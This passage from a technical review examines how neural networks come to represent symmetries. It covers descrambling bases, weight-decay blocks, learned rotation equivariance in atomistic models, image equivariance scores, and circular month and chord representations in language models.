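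At best, a search finds the space spanned by the group's matrices, which doesn't identify the group because different groups can span the same space. For example, for 8 items with one number each, the matrices that commute with all permutations are the same as those that commute with only the even ones. To decide between candidate groups, we have to turn them into transformations of the input and check whether the correct answers transform accordingly.

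### Choosing a basis by smoothness

We can also choose the coordinates that make a layer's signals easiest to read, without using a symmetry. In *Neural network interpretation using descrambler groups*, Amey, Keeley and colleagues (2021) insert $P^{-1}P$ between two operations in a network, which leaves the output unchanged. They absorb $P$ into the preceding weights and choose $P$ to optimise some measure of readability. The *descrambler group* is the set of allowed matrices $P$. The task need not be symmetric under these matrices, because they are only changes of coordinates.

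They studied a small network that estimates distances between parts of a molecule from a magnetic signal over time. The signal arrives in time order, but the hidden neurons have no natural order. Amey and colleagues allowed all rotations of the hidden features and chose the one that made the hidden signals as smooth as possible, minimising

$$\|D\,P\,W_1X\|^2,$$

where $X$ contains the training inputs and $D$ takes the second derivative. The first layer then looked like a digital filter. It removed high-frequency noise and the constant background, and appeared to rearrange the remaining frequencies to suit the physics of the signal. The second layer converted fast oscillations into short distances and slow ones into long distances.

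Sule, Spencer and Czaja (2023), in *On the limits of neural network explainability via descrambling*, solved the minimisation exactly, and their solution shows that some of the order comes from the method. An optimal choice is $P=TU^\top$, where the columns of $U$ are the principal components of the hidden signals, strongest first, and the columns of $T$ are waves, smoothest first. Descrambling therefore draws the strongest component as the slowest wave, the next as a slightly faster wave, and so on. If the layer's inputs vary equally in all directions, its descrambled weights are

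$$PW=\sum_n\sigma_n\,T_n v_n^\top,$$

where $\sigma_n$ and $v_n$ are the singular values and input directions of $W$. Even a random matrix would produce waves on the output side. The input directions $v_n$ do come from the network, but a curve that relates input to output frequencies could partly reflect the ranking by strength.

Amey and colleagues have better evidence than the plots. They built a replacement for the network from standard filters and a separate conversion from time to distance, and it performed similarly, although the filters sometimes needed adjusting. They also reached the same interpretation for 100 separately trained networks. This agreement is weaker evidence because they applied the same smoothness criterion to all of them.

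### Blocks without a symmetric task

Weight decay can produce blocks in a network whose task has no relevant symmetry. Ziyin (2024), in *Symmetry Induces Structure and Constraint of Learning*, traces them to the fact that exchanging two hidden neurons never changes a network's output. If the neurons have weight vectors $a$ and $b$, then

$$\|a\|^2+\|b\|^2=2\left\|\frac{a+b}{2}\right\|^2+\frac12\|a-b\|^2.$$

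Replacing both vectors with their average removes the last term. Strong enough weight decay therefore favours identical neurons, even if this makes the fit to the data slightly worse. Ziyin shows that noise from small batches or a high learning rate can have the same effect.

Ziyin trained ResNet18, a standard image classifier, on CIFAR-10 and computed the correlations between 128 neurons near the output across 2,000 test images. Sorting the neurons revealed blocks of strongly correlated neurons when the network was trained with a weight decay of 0.001, but such blocks were rare without weight decay. Both cases used the same images and labels, so the data alone can't explain the difference.

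The rank of a block helps distinguish the two causes. A group of identical neurons gives a block of rank 1, while the blocks in the modular-addition networks have rank 2. However, a one-dimensional irrep also gives rank 1, so a safer test is to transform the inputs and check whether the features transform according to the proposed irrep.

### Symmetries that the weights cannot show

A network can also learn a symmetry that is invisible in its weights. In *Observable- and Positional-Encoding-Dependent Symmetry Readout from Neural Network Weights*, Chiba, Sugiyama and Uranishi (2026) trained small networks to take a point in the plane and output its distance from the edge of a shape, counted as negative if the point is inside. As is common for such networks, a fixed *positional encoding* first turned the point's two coordinates into 48 sines and cosines.

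One encoding uses waves along the horizontal and vertical axes. A quarter-turn of the plane exchanges these waves and changes some signs, which is a linear operation on the 48 features. A rotation by 120 degrees turns them into slanted waves, which are not linear combinations of horizontal and vertical ones. If the shape is an equilateral triangle, the network can still learn an accurate and therefore nearly symmetric function, but there is no exact matrix $\rho(g)$ for the rotation to test the weights against. A second encoding, with waves along three axes 120 degrees apart, can represent the rotations of a triangle or hexagon but not a quarter-turn.

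Chiba and colleagues tested the matrix $G=W^\top W$ of the first layer, which does not depend on the order of the neurons. Their score is the relative change

$$\frac{\|\rho(g)G\rho(g)^{-1}-G\|}{\|G\|},$$

which is zero for perfect symmetry. If $\rho(g)$ does not exist, they use the orthogonal matrix that comes closest.

| Shape and rotation | Encoding | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Square, 90° | Two axes | about 0.2 |
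| Triangle, 120° | Three axes | 0.48 |
| Three-pointed star, 120° | Three axes | 0.35 |
| Hexagon and six-pointed star, 60° | Three axes | 0.33–0.39 |
| Hexagon and six-pointed star, 60° | Two axes | 0.71–0.81 |

None of these scores is below the threshold of 0.05 that Chiba and colleagues set for detection, so they compare scores with one another. We can also compare the scores with chance. For a first layer with 128 neurons, 48 inputs and independent random weights, about 72 per cent of the squared size of $G$ comes from a multiple of the identity, which no rotation changes. The other 28 per cent is unrelated to its rotated version, so the expected score is about $\sqrt{2\times0.28}\approx0.74$, ignoring biases. The hexagon scores are therefore close to chance with the wrong encoding and well below it with the right one.

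The score also makes small deviations look large. For a quarter-turn, a score of 0.2 means that only 1 to 2 per cent of the squared size of $G$ is outside the commutant. The triangle's score of 0.48 corresponds to 8 per cent, compared with 18 per cent for random weights.

We should therefore check that the encoding can represent a symmetry before concluding from the weights that the network lacks it. Comparing the network's outputs on original and transformed inputs avoids this problem but doesn't show how the layers produce the symmetry.

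### Removing a sector

We can test whether the output depends on a sector by deleting parts of the network, as in the experiments on group multiplication. We cannot tell this from the sector's size.

The simplest deletion replaces $W$ with its group average $\bar W$, which removes the asymmetric part of the weights. If the loss stays the same, the network does not need that part. If the loss rises sharply, that part is important, even when the symmetric share is 99 per cent.

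Replacing $W$ with $W(I-P_\lambda)$ tests a single sector by removing it from the layer's input. The effect should be compared with that of removing a random subspace of the same dimension, because removing a large enough sector would damage almost any network. For 8 interchangeable items, for example, the deviations from the mean take up seven of the eight dimensions. The result can also be harder to interpret if a sector serves several functions, as the uniform sector does in the graph-connectivity model.

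Setting features to zero can also disrupt a network by giving later layers unfamiliar inputs. If the data are symmetric and the features equivariant, the average feature vector $\bar h$ satisfies $\rho(g)\bar h=\bar h$, so it lies in the sector that the group leaves unchanged. Every other sector has mean zero, so setting it to zero doesn't change the average features. For the unchanging sector, we should replace the features with their mean instead of zero. Otherwise, the loss could rise because the inputs to the next ReLU have shifted, even if the network never used the variation in that sector.

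## Evidence from physical, image and language data

The clearest examples of block-diagonal weights so far come from small tasks whose symmetry researchers chose in advance. Atoms, photographs and text have symmetries too, but researchers who study networks trained on them have mostly measured features and outputs. Those measurements can show which irreps a layer's features contain. We have to examine the next layer's weights to find out whether it keeps those irreps apart.

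### Atomic models that learn rotation from examples

Chemists and physicists train networks to predict a material's energy, the forces on its atoms and its internal stress from the positions and types of the atoms. Rotating all the atoms leaves the energy unchanged and rotates the forces. The symmetry group consists of all rotations and reflections of space. Its irreps have angular orders 0, 1, 2 and so on, with dimensions 1, 3, 5 and so on. An energy has order 0 and a force has order 1. Each order comes in two versions that differ under reflection. For example, the cross product of two vectors is a pseudovector, which rotates like a vector but keeps its sign when we reverse every direction in space.

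Many networks for these predictions have the symmetry built in, but the developers of the Point-Edge Transformer (PET) instead train it on randomly rotated structures. In *How unconstrained machine-learning models learn physical symmetries*, Domina, Abbott and colleagues (2026) tracked PET's features and outputs over 2,000 passes through a varied set of molecules and materials.

Their measurement does not require the hidden action. For a fixed structure $x$, a feature's value $t(gx)$ is a function of the group element $g$, so a group Fourier transform can divide its average squared size into one share for each irrep. For example, if the group swaps two coordinates, the neuron $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$ has value 1 on the input $(1,0)$ and 0 after the swap. The half-sum and half-difference of these values are both $\tfrac12$, so the trivial and sign irreps each have a 50 per cent share.

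We saw earlier that this neuron and its mirrored twin form an exactly equivariant layer, so a neuron can have mixed shares even when the weights are perfectly block-diagonal. The features of an equivariant network usually occupy several sectors, so we can't tell from the shares alone whether the weights mix sectors.

### How the sectors appear during training

Before training, PET's outputs are almost entirely of order 0, and its predictions for every target stay that way for about the first 20 passes. Then order 1 abruptly becomes dominant in the force predictions, and the parts of the energy prediction that depend on orientation drop almost to zero. The order-2 part of the stress prediction appears only after about 200 passes.

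The architecture partly explains this sequence. PET's input features are distances and vectors, which have orders 0 and 1. The next layers process each pair of neighbouring atoms separately. They create features of higher order but no pseudovectors, since a cross product needs two vectors. Weak pseudovector features appear once attention combines several neighbours.

Building a pseudoscalar, a number that changes sign under reflection, takes three vectors. When Domina and colleagues trained PET to predict one, the error hardly changed for about 120 epochs, then fell steeply as the pseudoscalar sector became active in the later layers. PET learned the order-8 part of molecular electron densities only after they added functions of angular order up to 4 to the input. Functions up to order 2 were not enough. This intervention is better evidence than the sectors' shares that the network needs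 particular sectors.

### How large the remaining errors are

Domina and colleagues rotated each structure in many ways, rotated the predictions back and took their standard deviation as the equivariance error. The median ratio of this error to the model's total error was 10 per cent for energy, 31 per cent for forces and 26 per cent for stress. Because the true answers are equivariant, the squared equivariance error is one part of the squared total error, averaged over orientations. At a ratio of 31 per cent, removing all the asymmetry would therefore reduce a typical force error by only about 5 per cent.

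PET's last step is a linear readout, so we can test whether the readout weights cause its equivariance error. Suppose the last hidden features transformed linearly, $\phi(gx)=A(g)\phi(x)$. For any readout matrix $\theta$, the group average of $\rho(g)^{-1}\theta A(g)$ would then have no equivariance error and, averaged over orientations, no larger total error than $\theta$. Refitting the readout with a penalty on asymmetry should therefore remove nearly all the asymmetry without increasing the total error.

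The refit usually achieves much less. Domina and colleagues found modest gains, except for the order-0 part of the stress, where the refit halved the equivariance error. In a follow-up on the magnetic shielding of carbon nuclei, *Unconstrained learning of equivariant atomistic properties* (Abbott, Pegolo and colleagues, 2026), it reduced the error by only 2 to 11 per cent. Most of the remaining error must therefore come from features that do not transform exactly linearly, so better-sorted readout weights can't remove it.

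We should expect this for a continuous group. With the activations in the earlier table, a compatible hidden action can only permute, rescale or flip the sign of neurons. We can turn any rotation gradually into "do nothing", and a gradual change can't permute neurons or flip signs. Rescaling is impossible too, because repeating the rotation would make the features grow or shrink without limit. Every neuron would have to ignore rotations, and a linear readout can't build a force from such neurons. Networks with these activations can therefore only approximate the blocks for rotations, whereas they can have exact blocks for mirroring. (The argument doesn't cover PET's attention layers, which multiply features together.)

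Abbott and colleagues found that larger models generally had smaller equivariance errors and better accuracy. They also reduced the equivariance error of the larger shielding models by 13 to 25 per cent by giving each irrep of the output its own final nonlinear layers, although the features for the pseudovector part still consisted mostly of other irreps. Averaging $N$ separately trained models divided the equivariance error by about $\sqrt N$, as we would expect if the models break the symmetry in independent random ways.

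The remaining error matters only in some uses. In the audit *Reference-free certification of machine-learning interatomic potentials* (2026), models with built-in rotation symmetry scored above 0.98 for equivariance, while PET and two other model families that learn the symmetry from data scored near zero. In *Exact Symmetry as Algebra* (2026), Hoyos, Ubaru and colleagues used Orb-v3, which also learns the symmetry, to move the atoms of 150 crystals step by step towards equilibrium. For 47 per cent of the crystals, the symmetry of the final structure depended on the crystal's starting orientation. Projecting every force prediction onto the forces that the crystal's symmetry allows reduced this to 2 per cent.

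### A network with the sectors built in

For comparison, Hoyos and colleagues also examined a network built with e3nn, a software library for rotation-equivariant networks. Its hidden layer represents each atom with 32 scalars, 16 three-component vectors and 8 five-component features of order 2, for a total of 120 numbers. An equivariant matrix from this space to itself has 14,400 entries but only $32^2+16^2+8^2=1{,}344$ free parameters. The designers chose these sectors and multiplicities, but we can still study what information each sector holds after training.

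Hoyos and colleagues summed the squared length of every feature over each molecule's atoms and fitted a linear regression for each sector. The regressions predicted three properties of small organic molecules from the QM9 dataset. The table gives the share of variance explained ($R^2$) on test molecules.

| Property | Order 0 | Order 1 | Order 2 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy gap between electron levels | 0.944 | 0.625 | 0.413 | 0.948 |
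| Polarisability | 0.974 | 0.772 | 0.751 | 0.983 |
| Zero-point vibrational energy | 0.990 | 0.904 | 0.758 | 0.996 |

The order-0 sector scores highest on all three targets, as expected, because they are single numbers that rotation leaves unchanged. It also gives the regression 32 inputs, compared with 16 and 8 for the others. The high scores of the other sectors are harder to interpret. Sums over atoms, polarisability and vibrational energy all grow with the size of the molecule, so a sector could score well just by reflecting size. The regression also uses squared lengths, which a linear equivariant readout can't compute from vectors. The table therefore shows what an analyst can recover from each sector, not which sectors the network uses.

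The results come from one training run, although the pattern for the gap and the vibrational energy held in three runs. *Information Routing in Atomistic Foundation Models* (2026) gives related evidence for MACE, another network with built-in irreps, whose scalar and vector features tend to encode properties of the matching type.

### Image features under small distortions

In *SEIS*, Lin, Farrahi and Cai (2026) propose two scores for image networks that don't require a known symmetry group. They run images and slightly rotated, shifted and rescaled copies through a network and compare the two sets of features at each layer. The equivariance score is the average correlation between the two sets after the best linear recombination of positions in the image. The invariance score also requires the recombinations to be the same for both sets. Unrelated features score near zero on both.

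In a ResNet-18 trained to classify CIFAR-100, a set of tiny photographs in 100 categories, equivariance was about 0.95 in the early layers and fell with depth, while invariance rose. Augmentation with the same kinds of distortion raised equivariance in the deeper layers from about 0.45 to about 0.62, and invariance in the deepest layer from 0.28 to 0.41.

The increase shows that augmentation makes the distorted features easier to predict from the originals, but not that the features form a group representation. The scores don't measure whether the linear maps compose correctly, and rotations limited to 15 degrees don't form a group, since two in a row can exceed the limit. The scores also don't separate irreps.

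A low score can also be misleading. Lin and colleagues treat positions as the features and channels (the outputs of different filters) as repeated observations, so they compare each channel only with itself. If mirroring an image swaps two channels, as it does for the mirrored filter pairs described earlier, the score would drop even though the layer is exactly equivariant.

### Datasets that are less symmetric than their task

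Augmentation matters partly because real data often lack the symmetry that the task seems to have. A molecule's energy does not depend on its orientation, but a dataset may show every molecule in a standard orientation. Lawrence, Hofgard and colleagues (2025), in *To Augment or Not to Augment?*, test for this by randomly transforming half of a dataset and training a classifier to tell the two halves apart. If the data are symmetric, no classifier can do better than 50 per cent accuracy.

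On QM9, the classifier was right 98.3 per cent of the time, probably because the software that generated the molecules' shapes aligns them by default. For handwritten digits and quarter-turns, accuracy was 86.9 per cent. The maximum is 87.5 per cent, because a quarter of the random turns leave the digit upright, and a classifier that recognises every original must get those wrong. Symmetry under reordering also fails. In a collection of crystals written out as text for language models, a classifier detected shuffled lists of atoms with 95 per cent accuracy.

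The gradient argument for blocks needs symmetric data as well as symmetric answers. We can see the difference in the swap task by making the first example three times as common as the second, with weights 1.5 and 0.5. The symmetric matrix still fits both examples perfectly. But the first step from zero, in sum and difference coordinates, now gives

$$\begin{pmatrix}0.30&0.15\\0.05&0.10\end{pmatrix}$$

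where equal weights gave $\operatorname{diag}(0.3,\,0.1)$. Training still ends at $\operatorname{diag}(3,1)$, because the loss is zero there. If a network can't fit everything, though, it will favour the common orientations, and its weights can stay outside block form.

Augmentation restores the symmetry of the training data, but it can remove useful information. Lawrence and colleagues trained a classifier on ModelNet40, a set of three-dimensional shapes such as furniture, most of which stand upright. Random rotations during training reduced accuracy on the original test shapes from 78 to 62 per cent. On QM9, however, which is even more strongly aligned, augmentation reduced the error in predicting the size of the dipole moment from 0.275 to 0.245 debye.

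Two further measurements may explain the contrast. Orientation alone helps to predict a shape's category in ModelNet40 but is of little use for predicting the properties of a QM9 molecule. Small neighbourhoods within the molecules are also much less aligned than whole molecules, as shown by the classifier's accuracy of only 65.9 per cent on them. A network that builds its prediction from these neighbourhoods therefore processes them in many orientations even without augmentation.

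### Months, chords and stars

Language has no obvious symmetry group, but some families of words behave as if they had one. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, start from how often two words occur near each other. If $P_i$ is the frequency of word $i$ and $P_{ij}$ that of the pair, they define

$$M_{ij}=\frac{P_{ij}-P_iP_j}{\tfrac12(P_{ij}+P_iP_j)},$$

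which is positive if the words appear together more often than chance. Earlier work had shown that simple word-embedding models, which assign a vector to each word, learn the leading eigenvectors of $M$, each scaled by the square root of its eigenvalue.

When $i$ and $j$ are months, $M_{ij}$ depends mainly on how far apart they are in the year. $M$ then approximately commutes with shifting the calendar, so its eigenvectors are sines and cosines. As a smaller example, suppose $M$ covers the four seasons, with entries of 1 for a season with itself, 0.5 for neighbouring seasons and 0.2 for opposite ones. The uniform vector has eigenvalue 2.2 and drops out when we subtract the mean. "Winter minus summer" and "spring minus autumn" both have eigenvalue 0.8, and the alternating pattern has 0.2. The two leading coordinates therefore place the seasons evenly around a circle.

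Karkada and colleagues found the predicted circle of months both in embeddings trained on Wikipedia and inside large language models. The circle remained in the embeddings even when they deleted all co-occurrences between months, because the use of many other words, such as "ski", also depends on the season. Historical years form an open curve. Its coordinates are still waves, but they don't complete a whole number of cycles over the range, because a timeline with two ends has no cyclic symmetry.

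Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, extend the theory to other groups. Their best example is the 24 major and minor chords. Transpositions and inversions of these chords form the symmetry group of a regular 12-sided polygon, which is non-commutative. In 371 Bach chorales, averaging $M$ over this group reduces its free parameters from 300 to 19, and the averaged matrix still explains 82 per cent of the variation in $M$. None of 2,000 random relabellings of the chords came close to that percentage. The two leading coordinates lie almost entirely in one two-dimensional irrep and arrange the chords in the circle of fifths, a standard diagram in music theory. The same arrangement appears in the features of ChordBERT, a small transformer trained on chord sequences, at a layer the researchers chose because it showed the pattern strongly.

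They also reanalysed the features of language models prompted about the positions of 188 stars and constellations. In five of the seven models, the leading coordinates followed the irreps of three-dimensional rotation in the sequence 1, 2, 3. In the largest model, the angle between two objects in the sky explained about half of the variation in their features' similarity, so much of the structure has another source. The theorems in both papers concern word embeddings, and the match with large language models is an empirical observation.

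Finding that a model represents the months in a circle isn't enough to show how it calculates with them. Karkada and colleagues cite work by Joshua Engels and others suggesting that language models use circular features for modular addition. But according to the title of a 2026 paper by Sheridan Feucht and others, which they also cite, the model Llama "uses base-10 addition to reason about cyclic concepts".

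### Blocks in the weights themselves

Apart from the networks with built-in sectors, none of these studies reports blocks in a mixing matrix. The closest result for language is in the word-embedding table, a weight matrix with one row per word. In the rows for the months, each leading column contains mostly one frequency, much like the input weights of a network that learns modular addition. But this table turns words into features, so it is not a mixing matrix. For images, the closest evidence is Bökman and Kahl's test of merging a network with its mirrored copy, which measures accuracy rather than the size of the off-block weights.

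There is also less reason to expect blocks in language models. Replacing each month with the next while leaving words like "Christmas" and "ski" in place changes the statistics of the text, so the training loss does not have this symmetry. Any blocks would have to be approximate and confined to the few directions that encode the months.

The methods described earlier could test for such blocks in an attention head's merged key-query matrix, restricted to the 11 directions that distinguish the 12 months in the model's features. If the scores between months depend only on the interval between them, this 11 by 11 matrix commutes with the calendar shift. Matrices that commute with the shift have 11 free numbers out of 121, so the symmetric share would have to be well above the 9 per cent expected by chance to be evidence of symmetry.
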